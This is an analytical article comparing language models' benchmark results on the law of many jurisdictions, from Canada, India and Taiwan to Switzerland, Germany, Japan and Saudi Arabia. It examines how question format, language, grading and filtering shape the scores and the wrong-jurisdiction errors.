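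Lawhive, a consumer law company, has used the same kind of public question to promote its own AI system. Legal Futures' *Lawrence the ‘AI paralegal’ passes SQE with flying colours* reports that the system scored 74% when Lawhive tested it on the regulator's 90 sample questions. The most recent pass mark was 53%. Publicly available questions may have been in a model's training data, so a high score on them is weaker evidence than the same score on unseen questions. Still, the exam results are a reason not to assume that a model will always score lower on the law of a smaller common-law jurisdiction than on US law.

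### Reading Canadian judgments

Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026) measures how well a model reads Canadian judgments, and provides little evidence of how much Canadian law it remembers. The model receives Canadian court decisions along with each question, and the decisions postdate its training data. Depending on the question, the model must pick the most relevant precedent for a given situation from several cases, find the exact passage that explains a term, or work with calculations, tables or the order of events. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, built the current version, CaseLaw v2, with Jurisage, a legal technology start-up.

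As of 4 May 2026, Grok 4.3 ranked first of 54 models with 79.3%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 73.4% and GPT-4.1 with 69.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.4%, GPT-5.5 66.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.8%. The small open model GPT OSS 20B scored lowest, at 43.8%.

Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and stopped running it on new models, saying that performance had "saturated". The word usually means that the best models score close to the maximum, as they did on the first version, where scores approached 90%. It doesn't fit this version well, because the best score is 79% and Vals AI still notes significant room for improvement on the benchmark's page.

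Scores do seem to have stopped rising with newer models. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did better than the later GPT-5.5. This may be because part of the remaining gap came from the questions or the grading. For example, an answer that must consist only of the relevant excerpt can lose marks for quoting too much or too little. The grader was also a language model, GPT-5.1, which came second in the ranking it graded. Vals AI does not say whether either of these affected the scores, but they are reasons not to read 79% as the limit of what models can understand in a Canadian judgment.

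Vals AI reports that models often found only part of the relevant text and relied on general knowledge for the rest, although their instructions told them not to. This may be the most useful finding for a Canadian lawyer, because foreign rules could enter an answer this way even when the prompt contains the right judgment. Vals AI does not report whether this happened, and it gives no scores for a matching set of US judgments.

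### Harvey's tasks for the UK and Australia

Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2026) announced BigLaw Bench Global, a set of tasks covering the UK, Australia and Spain. More than two dozen local experts helped build the tasks, which resemble work at a large law firm. In one Australian task, the model must read several documents and decide whether an infrastructure fund needs foreign investment approval to buy 20.5% of a waste-to-energy project. A UK task concerns an executive who sold shares before the announcement of a failed drug trial.

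Harvey says that leading models now meet around 90% of the criteria on its original benchmark, and that they struggled more in its separate research as tasks became more local. It published no scores by country or figures from the separate research with the announcement. Harvey sells legal AI and has a commercial interest in showing that general models need help with local law and that its own product works in many countries.

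Even with scores, comparing the countries would be difficult. Harvey let its experts choose the tasks they considered valuable in their own jurisdiction. This makes each national set more realistic, but a lower score for Australia than for the UK might only mean that the Australian experts chose harder tasks.

### India

Models' results on Indian law can depend heavily on the type of question. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested models without retrieval or other tools on 6,218 multiple-choice questions from four public exams, under the official rules, including the penalty for wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average score of the top human candidates on all four exams. On the first-stage exam for the Delhi Judicial Service, which recruits judges, it averaged 182.5 out of 200, compared with 162.7 for the top candidates. GPT-5 Chat equalled the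 top candidates, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 150.7.

These results somewhat overstate knowledge of Indian law. About half of the questions come from an undergraduate admission test, which people take before studying law. The exam papers and official answers were also public, so some may have been in the training data.

Juvekar and colleagues then tested three models on written papers from the 2023 exam for Advocates-on-Record, the only lawyers who may file cases in India's Supreme Court. Five such advocates marked the models' answers alongside those of the exam's top candidate, without knowing which were which. Averaging the five advocates' marks for each paper gives:

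| Paper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Gemma 3 27B | Top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and procedure | 68 | 60 | 41 | 82 |
| Advocacy and ethics | 72 | 64 | 59 | 72 |
| Leading cases | 62 | 46 | 51 | 74 |

Four of the five advocates who marked the scripts on leading cases put Gemini 12 to 18 marks behind the top human candidate, and the fifth gave the two scripts equal marks. These marks do not support Juvekar and colleagues' description of the result as a statistical tie. Gemini matched the top candidate only on ethics, and fell well short on the two papers that depend most on Indian procedure and precedent.

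The advocates also noted that some answers left out the controlling precedent and that others cited a famous case without explaining its relevance. Juvekar and colleagues dropped the exam's drafting paper from the comparison after a pilot in which an examiner found Gemini's draft impossible to mark because it ignored the required format. The top candidate is a demanding standard, so a model could do worse than that person and still do better than many practising lawyers.

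An older study found a similar split between general and local skills. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, tested five models from early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on a consumer dispute about an insect in a restaurant drink. Fifty law students rated the models' work against a junior lawyer's without knowing who had produced it. The models often matched or beat the lawyer at drafting and identifying issues, but were weak at legal research, where they frequently made up material. Hemrajani suggests that models may have seen little Indian law because less of it is publicly available. This is plausible, but a single dispute under one country's law cannot confirm it.

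### Singapore, Hong Kong and places without a score

For Singapore, *SG-LegalCite* (2026) tests whether a system can find the right citation for a set of facts, not whether it can answer legal questions. Among the older and smaller language models, a general-purpose one did better than all those trained specifically on legal text. *SG-LegalCite* suggests that the legal models may have transferred poorly partly because their training texts came from other jurisdictions. Legal training is therefore little assurance of reliability in Singapore unless the developer says which jurisdictions the training texts came from.

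The clearest evidence for Hong Kong is a 2023 study by Hargreaves, cited by Hemrajani, in which ChatGPT did well in law school subjects that need mostly general knowledge, such as jurisprudence, but received an F in employment law and company law, which depend on local rules. Newer benchmarks do not show whether this has changed. *HKCanto-Eval* (2025) reports strong performance on legal questions, but those questions were only in Chinese, so the result does not separate the effect of local law from that of language. *SafeLawBench* (2025) includes Hong Kong scenarios and gives GPT-4o an average of about 80%, but breaks this figure down by topic, not by jurisdiction.

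None of the tests above measures performance on the law of Nigeria, Kenya or South Africa, or of a very small jurisdiction such as Barbados, though such tests may exist elsewhere. The lack of a score means that a model's accuracy is unmeasured, not that it is poor. The Australian results suggest checking first for borrowed English rules, but the harm these would do depends on the subject. An English answer may well be right in an area where Barbadian courts follow English precedent, but the same answer could be wrong in South Africa, whose private law is largely Roman-Dutch in origin.

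## Civil-law systems and the causes of score gaps

Tests of Australian, Indian or English law share a language with tests of US law. Tests of civil-law systems usually differ from US tests in both language and law, and most of them use national or university exams with their own formats and pass marks. A low score could come from the legal tradition, the language, the amount of relevant text the model learned from, the difficulty of the exam or the form of the questions. A few studies vary one of these factors at a time, but most of the best-known results come from studies that do not.

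### Taiwan's exams and judgments

Taiwan has a civil-law system with strong German and Japanese influences, and its government publishes past exams and court judgments. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) used this material to test 13 models released between March 2024 and December 2025. They used 16,493 four-option multiple-choice questions from official exams held between 2020 and 2024, as well as 117 essay questions from the exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors. They also gave the models the facts of 535 criminal cases, five for each of 107 offence categories, and asked for the applicable provisions and the court's decision.

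The table shows six of the models. The essay column gives the share of the official marking guides' 580 points that each model covered fully correctly.

| Model | Multiple choice | Essay points | Prison term within three months | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0% | 28% | 50% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 76.7% | 29% | 40% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.9% | 28% | 39% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 20% | 22% | 2.4% |
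| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 9% | 17% | 2.0% |
| Llama-Taiwan 8B | 44.9% | 1% | 57% | 9.9% |

On the multiple-choice questions, nearly all the models did well on constitutional law, which has few provisions and seldom changes. They did worse on administrative law, which is spread over many obscure and often amended statutes. All 13 models failed the same 290 questions, which concern 149 statutes, including the one that sets up the National Palace Museum.

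Some of the other failures involved well-known law. In one question, a widowed parent gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving 3 million. Eleven models split the 3 million equally. Under Article 1173 of the Civil Code, however, the money for the shop counts as an advance on the inheritance, while the money for studying does not. The sum to divide is therefore 4.5 million, and the son who studied abroad receives 2.25 million. The models' answer follows a sensible general rule, so a reader who did not know Article 1173 would have no reason to doubt it.

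For the essays, Chen and colleagues compared the models with human candidates from 2021 to 2024. A future lawyer must finish in the top third at the essay stage and score more than 400 points. The models did not take the Chinese composition paper, and without it the required score is about 350. Five models reached that level. None reached the threshold for judges and prosecutors, roughly the top 5% to 10% of candidates. Qwen3-235B scored highest among the models, but the top 3% of human candidates scored over 100 points more.

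These comparisons are less reliable than they seem, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the models' essays, while human examiners marked the candidates'. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' marks for legal essays correlated closely with experts' marks. But if a grader gave every essay exactly 50 points more than the experts did, the two sets of marks would still correlate perfectly, and the extra points could carry a model over a threshold. Both graders were also among the models tested, though neither came first when the two graders' marks were averaged. Qwen3-235B came first, even though it covered far fewer points fully correctly than GPT-5. Chen and colleagues do not explain this reversal, though the exam totals weight the points differently and leave out 2020.

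The models did worst on citations, which none of them got right even 10% of the time. The measure is strict. Software extracted the provisions cited in each judgment and each model's answer and compared them down to the article, paragraph, subparagraph and item. If a judgment cites the first paragraph of an article and the model cites only the article, an exact comparison counts the model as wrong, although a lawyer would find the rule immediately. Chen and colleagues mention no partial credit. The model would also have to list any provisions on sentencing or confiscation that the judgment cites.

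Each model's shares of correct, non-existent and inapplicable citations add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares of citations, not cases. A score below 10% therefore does not mean that the model misidentified the offence in nine out of ten cases. A second score that ignored subdivisions of articles would have shown how much of the failure was due to the form of the citations. Form is unlikely to explain all of it, because Chen and colleagues classed 24% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's citations as references to non-existent provisions.

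Llama-Taiwan 8B, a small model trained on Taiwanese text, had the best citations and the most accurate prison terms, but did badly on the exams. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model having memorised court judgments. A model's ability to predict a prison term is therefore not good evidence that it can explain the relevant law.

### Exams in Switzerland, Germany, Japan and Brazil

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni et al., 2025) uses 340 law exams that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023. The exams cover Swiss, European and international law, partly in German and partly in English. On the open questions, GPT-5 scored 70.2 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 62.8. Three language models graded every answer, and the lowest mark counted. In a check on 50 answers, this method came closer to the experts' average than an individual expert usually did. On multiple-choice questions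 with 16 options, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, both scoring about 52%. Models generally did worse in German than in English, and worse on Swiss law than on international law.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 581 published German law exam cases. German law students learn to solve a case in four steps: name the provision that might apply, define its elements, match each element to the facts, and state the result. Examiners mark all four steps, so a correct conclusion alone earns little. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers on the German scale, where 4 points out of 18 is a pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 83% of the cases, GPT-5.4 78% and Claude Opus 4.7 76%. Among models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 45% and Llama 4 only 4%. The weaker models often wrote well-organised answers based on the wrong provision, while the strongest tended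 to write too much and analyse too little.

The Japanese results are much lower, but they come from older models. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had law faculty mark 189 essays by o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The average was 25.6 out of 100, and a candidate who scores below 25 in the real exam fails outright. Claude 3 Opus did best, with 37.1, when the prompt included sample answers and the relevant statutes.

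In Brazil, models from 2024 already did well on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, which has 80 questions and a pass mark of 40. According to *LegalScore* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet got between 63 and 75 right on each of ten past exams, and GPT-4o between 62 and 71. The written part is harder to score. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two benchmarks, one with 105 essay and drafting questions from the written part and the guidelines that human examiners use, and the other based on exams for Brazilian judges.

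Test material also exists for South Korea and Saudi Arabia, which international comparisons often leave out. *KoBLEX* (2025) contains open-ended questions on Korean law, each with the provisions needed to answer it, and *ALARB* (2025) contains more than 13,000 cases from Saudi commercial courts.

The scores of 81% in Taiwan, 52% in Zurich and 25.6 in Japan come from different models, tasks and graders, so ranking these countries by score would be a mistake.

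### Question format

Fan and colleagues isolated the effect of question format by varying it while keeping the legal content and the model the same. Each of their 385 questions contains five statements that may be true or false, and each answer option is one combination, such as "only the first and third are true". Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right combination 69% of the time from four options, but only 36% from 32. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 54% to 22%.

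Fewer lucky guesses explain only part of this fall. Suppose that a model knew the answer to a share s of the questions and guessed evenly on the rest. With k options it would score

s + (1 − s)/k

Gemini's 69% with four options implies that s is about 58%, so with 32 options it should still have scored about 59%. Partial knowledge explains the rest of the gap. Five true-or-false statements have exactly 32 combinations, so when all 32 are options, the model must judge every statement correctly. With four options, knowing two or three of the statements is often enough to rule out the others. If a model judges each statement correctly 81% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five right 0.81⁵, or 35%, of the time. The same knowledge of Swiss law could therefore produce a score of 81%, 69% or 36%, depending on the question format.

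A similar comparison is possible in Japan, where two studies used the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. *JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) split ten years of questions into 3,464 true-or-false statements. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.72, and the best result was 0.86, for Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning and four worked examples. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) kept the original format, in which misjudging one statement can make the whole answer wrong. On the 2024 exam, GPT-4.1 averaged 67 points out of 175, well below the pass mark of 93, though its F1 score alone might suggest that it was close to passing. After Shin trained it on earlier exams in the original format and had it check its own answers, the average rose to 94.7, just above the pass mark.

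Output format requirements can affect scores even more. In Cao and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.06, apparently the lowest of all 26 models. The prompt asked for a bare 1 or 0, but the model nearly always added an explanation, and the software counted every such answer as "false". The same model scored 0.75 when the prompt included four worked examples showing the format.

Question format can also change how models or subjects compare. Llama 4 correctly answered 77% of short yes/no questions about German law and Gemini 3.1 Pro 83%, but their pass rates on full cases were 4% and 83%. In LEXam, models did better on public law than on private law when the questions were open, but better on private law when they were multiple choice. A claim that a model is weak in some area of law, or in some country, needs evidence from more than one format.

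### Exam difficulty

A score of 60% may be excellent on one exam and a failing mark on another. Researchers can instead compare models across countries by their rank among human candidates, provided that in each country the models and candidates answer the same questions and the same examiners mark all the scripts without knowing who wrote them.

Nagl and colleagues came closest to this with 15 new German cases. The participants, mostly law students, spent at most two hours on each case. They passed 52% of the time without AI and 88% of the time when they could use any language model they liked. On their own, GPT-5.4 passed all 15 cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 14 each. The same language model graded all the solutions, and on 45 of them its marks were on average almost identical to those of human reviewers who did not know the author. The Taiwanese comparison lacks such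 a check on how strict the grading was.

However, the highest and lowest marks that three human reviewers gave the same solution typically differed by about 24 points out of 100. With 15 cases and so much disagreement, the test supports the claim that these models did better on such cases than students working alone, but it is weak evidence of which model is best. The students were also not qualified lawyers preparing a real case.

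Ranks are also hard to compare across countries because the candidates differ. Taiwanese candidates must pass an earlier stage before they write essays, so a model in the top third has outscored most of an already selected group. Overall, about 11% of candidates qualify as lawyers and 1% to 2% as judges or prosecutors. The two exams share their essay questions and differ mainly in how they weight the subjects. A model that passes as a lawyer but fails as a judge therefore fails mostly because the second threshold is higher, not because of weaker knowledge of what judges do.

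The Japanese essays that Choi and colleagues had law faculty mark included none written by humans, so it is unclear whether the faculty were as strict as the official examiners. This alone makes it impossible to tell how much of the difference between the Japanese and German results comes from the exam, and the German test also used newer models.

### Language

The most direct way to test the effect of language is to translate the questions and keep the law the same. Chen and colleagues had the 2024 Taiwanese questions translated into English and into the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland. GPT-4o's average accuracy hardly changed. In English, it did better on the statute on officials' property declarations, which borrows from US ethics law and has close English equivalents, but worse on tax rules and other areas that depend on Taiwanese numerical limits. A translator who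 chooses the right technical term may also give the model a hint that the original did not contain.

Translating a question can unintentionally change which country's law a model applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that the language of a question affects which jurisdiction a model assumes. A question about notice periods that names no country may get an answer based on one country's law when asked in German and another's when asked in English. A test meant to measure only the effect of language must therefore name the jurisdiction in every version of the question.

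Switzerland allows researchers to compare a model's performance across languages without translating anything themselves. Its federal statutes are equally authoritative in German, French and Italian, so a question about the Swiss Code of Obligations has the same answer in each language. LEXam is Swiss and bilingual, but it doesn't allow this comparison because its German and English questions come from different exams, which the researchers deliberately left untranslated. Many of the courses cover international or comparative law, so a lower score in German could reflect Swiss law, the German language or harder exams.

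Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, reran LEXam on two smaller Google models:

| Model | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, German | Open questions, English | Open questions, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 40% | 3.71 out of 5 | 2.77 out of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 51% | 4.14 out of 5 | 3.62 out of 5 |

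From the older model to the newer one, the gap between the languages grew from 8 to 23 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions but nearly halved on the open ones. The same table could therefore support a claim that Google's models were getting better at German law or a claim that they were getting worse.

EU law allows a cleaner comparison because the same texts exist in all the official languages. Ioannou and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 200 EU legal acts in each of six languages and asked it to assign topics from a list of 567. F1 ranged only from 0.18 in Bulgarian to 0.21 in English, French and Swedish. Maltese, which has only about half a million speakers, scored 0.20. When the model had to produce key phrases for judgments of the EU's highest court, it did as well in Maltese as in English, and worst in Greek.

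These results suggest that language alone has little effect on how well a model reads a legal text it is given. However, all the topic scores were too low to leave much room for differences, and neither task tests recall of the law. Language may matter more for weaker models, since the small model Llama 3.1 8B did much worse at summarising EU law in Bulgarian and Greek than in English or French. Part of that difference may come from the score, which counts overlapping words and can be unreliable for non-Latin alphabets.

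*SwiLTra-Bench* (2025) found that models translated Swiss legal texts about equally well to and from German, French and Italian. Scores were lower for translations from English, possibly because the English versions are non-binding and less precise translations. The similar scores for the three main Swiss languages make a large gap between them less likely, but a model can translate a rule well without being able to recall it.

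The reverse design keeps the language and changes the legal system. Germany, Austria and Switzerland each have their own civil code, all available in German. A researcher could ask a model about the same dispute under each country's law, changing only the country's name in the German question. If the model did well on German law and badly on Austrian law, its command of German could not be the reason. BenGER and LEXam cannot replace this experiment, because their questions and marking differ. A Portuguese version would also be possible, again with matched questions. Brazil has several exam benchmarks, and *LegalBench.PT* (Canaverde, Pires and colleagues, 2025) provides one for Portugal, with results from Portuguese lawyers for comparison.

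*Place Matters* explains that a fair comparison has to start from the same practical problem in each place, because bodies of legislation differ in size and subject. Yang and colleagues apply the same principle by changing only the jurisdiction in a set of facts. One recent five-country benchmark instead takes each country's questions from its own court registry. This is more realistic, but it cannot separate the law's effect on scores from the effects of language and the mix of cases.

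### Amount of text

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) separates the effects of law and language more clearly than any other study so far. It compares the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one of the most discussed laws on the internet, with Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which is recent and much less widely covered. In July 2026, Alrajeh gave three free or open models 60 questions about each law, in both Arabic and English. Most questions asked which article governs some matter, or whether a named article does. Others had no correct article, and the prompt always allowed the model to say so.

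The results below combine all the question types:

| Model | GDPR | Saudi law | English questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 89% | 29% | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91% | 32% | 55% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 46% | 76% | 65% |

The models scored 47 to 60 percentage points lower on the Saudi law than on the GDPR. Switching from English to Arabic had a smaller effect, with two models scoring 5 and 11 points lower and the third scoring 9 points higher. When asked directly for the governing article, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law.

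Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of 720 planned answers, including just 55 from Gemini, but the difference between the laws is far too large for the missing answers to explain. The result also covers only a narrow skill, recalling article numbers. These are arbitrary facts of the kind that Kalai and Vempala's theory concerns, and a model may correctly state that a company must report a data breach but not which article says so. The wrong numbers were often close, and for answerable Saudi questions 40% of them were within three articles of the right one. The models gave their false citations an average confidence of 0.91.

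Alrajeh attributes the gap to how well the training data covers each law. That is the most likely explanation, but the study did not measure coverage, and the Saudi law also differs in age and structure. A stronger test would count how often each article of a single statute is mentioned in a large collection of web text, then check whether accuracy rises with those counts. Using one statute would hold the language, legal tradition and drafting style constant. The Taiwanese results also support Alrajeh's explanation, since the questions that every model got wrong were scattered across little-known statutes, with few on each, but Chen and colleagues did not count mentions either.

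### Are codes easier for models than case law?

If language models learn best what is explicit and often repeated, civil-law systems should suit them. A code states its rules explicitly in one numbered text, which governments, courts and law firms copy many times. A judge-made rule may have to be pieced together from several long judgments, each tied to its own facts.

The Japanese essays provide the most direct support. Choi and colleagues had a law graduate check every mention of a statute or precedent. Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 14.8% were false, compared with 66.9% of 441 mentions of precedents. Both kinds of source are from one country and were mentioned in the same answers, in one language, so neither the language nor the exam's difficulty can explain the difference.

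Even so, the comparison favours statutes in two ways. A third of the essays came from prompts that supplied the relevant statutes but no matching set of precedents, so the models could copy the statutes. A statute such as the Civil Code is also far better known than most individual judgments. A fair test would match statutory rules and precedents by how often other texts mention them, and check whether models know their content as well as their citations.

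A counterargument is that a code's precise wording creates its own opportunities for error. A small amendment can reverse an answer while most of the training data still describes the old rule. Chen and colleagues cite *LawShift*, a test on amendments to Chinese criminal law, in which leading models kept applying outdated concepts. Statutes also leave details to regulations. The Saudi law does this with its deadline for reporting data breaches, and when Alrajeh asked models which article of the statute set deadlines of this kind, six of the nine answers falsely named one. In the German exams, some models chose the wrong provision at the first step, before their reasoning could help.

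Civil-law systems still need case law, because courts give a code's general terms their meaning. Japanese bar exam questions, for example, often ask for an answer in line with the Supreme Court's precedents. A model that can reproduce an article of a code may still misstate how courts apply it. This could be a particular problem in countries such as Germany, where most lower-court judgments are unpublished.

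Evidence from common-law countries also counts against a general advantage for written rules. The models Hariri and Ho tested on US state unemployment statutes did little better than chance without retrieval, although those rules are explicit, numbered and in English. This result is closer to the failure on the Saudi law than to the success on the GDPR. How well known a rule is seems to matter more than whether a legislature or a court made it, and even when a code is well known, a model can be unreliable on the regulations and judgments around it.

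None of these studies isolates the effect of legal tradition, but researchers could test it in Canada. Quebec's private law is civil law, and its Civil Code has official French and English versions. New Brunswick is a common-law province that also works in both languages. Researchers could ask a model about the same lease, sale and accident disputes under each province's law, in French and in English, choosing disputes whose governing rules appear about equally often in public text. If accuracy still differed between the provinces in both languages, legal tradition would be a plausible cause. Until someone runs such a test, the label "civil law" is a poor basis for predicting a model's accuracy in a particular country.

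## Answers that apply the wrong jurisdiction's law

A model may get a question about local law wrong because it never learned the rule, or because it gives another jurisdiction's rule instead. Feng's test of Medicaid income limits produced answers that were correct for a different state, even though every question named the state. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New Mexico's limit for infants as 405% of the federal poverty level, which is New York's figure.

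Answers that give another state's figure are often difficult to tell apart from outdated ones. Feng counted an answer as another state's figure only if the model gave it twice and it matched neither a common federal threshold nor any of the correct state's own figures since 2018. By this count, GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's figure for 25 of 153 questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 10. Counting every repeated wrong answer that matched another state would have raised the totals to 47 and 37. Claude's answer of 41% for parents in Oklahoma, for example, is Iowa's current figure but also Oklahoma's own from 2018, so the model may have been out of date. Some of the remaining matches could be coincidences, because the 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit.

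Users are less likely to notice a wrong-jurisdiction error than an invented case. A search will usually expose an invented case, but a statute from another jurisdiction is real, covers the right topic and says what the model claims. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, point out that common scores miss such errors because the statement "may be true somewhere else". One of their examples is a Californian trial court's order presented as binding law in a housing dispute in British Columbia. Lawyers routinely check whether a source binds the court hearing their case, but a tenant may not know to do so.

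Other sources of advice may catch some of these errors. In a UK survey described in JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, only 6% of the 233 people who had used a chatbot for a legal dispute relied on it alone. The survey did not measure how accurate the chatbots' answers were or whether other sources corrected their errors.

### How CrossLex tests for confusion between jurisdictions

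The earlier example about a girl's online membership comes from CrossLex, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026. They chose 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law that arise in China, California and Germany alike. For each issue, they recorded each jurisdiction's rule and its legal sources, and wrote seven fact patterns that do not hint at the jurisdiction. The language model Qwen3.6-Plus drafted multiple-choice questions from the resulting 385 fact patterns. The wrong options imitate typical mistakes, such as reversing the outcome or applying another jurisdiction's rule. After checks by other models and legally trained reviewers, 6,149 questions remained, and about a fifth of them form the test set.

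The questions belong to three tasks:

- **Single jurisdiction:** the question names one jurisdiction, and the model picks the right conclusion.
- **Combination:** each option gives a conclusion for all three jurisdictions, and the model picks the option that is right throughout.
- **Matching:** the model receives a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each jurisdiction. The answer counts as correct only if all three assignments are right.

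In the membership case, a matching question might offer "the contract stands until she cancels it" and several versions of a rule requiring parental approval. The model would have to match the first with California and choose the right versions for China and Germany.

For seven of the 17 models, the table shows the share of questions each answered correctly without retrieval or worked examples. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

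| Model | Single jurisdiction | Combination | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.8% | 86.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

Yang and colleagues call the drop in the last column a "binding gap". They interpret it to mean that models can recognise the right legal conclusions but often fail to match each one to the right legal system.

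### The Grounded Joint score

CrossLex also asks for legal sources, and Yang and colleagues combine answers and citations in a measure called Grounded Joint. For N questions, it is

Grounded Joint = (1/N) · Σₙ [answer n is correct] · F1ₙ

The bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. F1ₙ measures how well the model's citations for question n match the reference list. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's citations that are on the list and R is the share of the list that the model cites.

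Suppose a question is about the girl's contract under German law, and the reference list contains sections 107 and 108 of the Civil Code. A model chooses the right conclusion and cites sections 107, 108 and 110. Precision (P) is 2/3, recall (R) is 1 and F1 is 0.8, so the question adds 0.8 to the sum. If the model chooses the Californian conclusion with the same citations, the question adds nothing.

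On the single-jurisdiction task, GPT-5.6 scored only 59.8% on Grounded Joint, although 99.6% of its answers were correct. The best score was GLM-5.2's 66.6%. Grounded Joint depends heavily on how complete the reference lists are, so these figures do not mean that a third or more of the answers had no legal basis. In the example above, the model loses a fifth of the credit because it mentions section 110, the pocket money rule, which a German lawyer might well want to see. The measure is more useful for comparing models on the same questions, or the same model with and without retrieval or further training, than for measuring how often a model's legal sources are right.

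### Why the near-perfect scores prove little

Before the legal reviewers saw a question, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each answered it without seeing the proposed answer. Yang and colleagues kept the question only if all three models chose the same answer and cited suitable law. This filter is a sensible way to find badly written questions, but it also removes sound questions that any of the three models got wrong, which are the ones most likely to reveal a weakness.

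A model that knows the German rule on only 60 of 100 issues would score 100% if the test kept only those 60, the same score as a model that knew all 100. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are direct successors of two of the models used to filter the questions, so the filtering partly explains their near-perfect scores. Claude Opus 4.8 comes from a different developer, but it would also benefit if models tend to find the same questions hard. These scores therefore cannot show that leading models now know German law as well as Californian law.

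Some gaps between jurisdictions were still visible despite the filter. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, answered 95% of the single-jurisdiction questions correctly for China, 91% for California and 61% for Germany. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96%, 86% and 73%. The percentages imply about 77 test questions per jurisdiction, so each question is worth about 1.3 points. That is too few questions to rank the leading models, but Qwen3-14B's 34-point gap between China and Germany is unlikely to be chance.

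### How much of the matching failure comes from the format?

The same filter makes the low matching scores hard to explain. Matching questions also had to pass it, so GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 had agreed on an answer to each one. Yet their successors got 56% to 70% of the test questions wrong. It is unlikely that all three developers released a new model that had lost so much legal knowledge.

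Yang and colleagues also report matching accuracy for each jurisdiction, which makes it possible to calculate how many of the three assignments were wrong in an average failed question. They report citation F1 for all answers, and their Grounded Joint score counts it only for correct answers, so the difference between the two scores is the contribution from wrong answers. For GPT-5.6, this is 18.7 − 16.0 = 2.7 points. Dividing that by the 56.3% of questions it failed gives an average citation F1 of about 5% on those questions. These calculations assume that all the scores cover the same questions and weight each question equally.

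| Model | Questions failed | Wrong assignments per failed question (out of 3) | Citation F1 on failed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 1.3 | 48% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 28% | 1.3 | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37% | 1.4 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 | 56% | 2.8 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 2.8 | 5% |

Most of GPT-5.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures were probably caused by answers that were blank, cut off or in a form that the scoring software could not read, rather than by legal confusion. A model that confused China with Germany would usually still get California right and cite some relevant provisions. When these two models failed, they got almost every assignment wrong and cited almost nothing suitable. On the questions they answered correctly, their average citation F1 was 37% for GPT-5.6 and 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, also beat both of them on the separate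 scores for California and Germany. This explanation is an inference, because Yang and colleagues do not say how many answers were unreadable.

The failures of Claude, Qwen and GLM look more like real mistakes, though not necessarily wrong-jurisdiction errors. If each conclusion in the pool fits only one jurisdiction, swapping two of them produces two wrong assignments. But Claude averaged 1.3 wrong assignments per failure, so at least two thirds of its failures involved only one. In those cases, it must have picked a conclusion that was wrong in every jurisdiction or used one conclusion twice.

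Part of the drop may also come from the matching task having harder questions. It relies more on facts that lead to different outcomes in the three places, and it makes wrong answers harder to eliminate. In the combination task, a model that is sure of the outcome in California can discard every option that gets it wrong.

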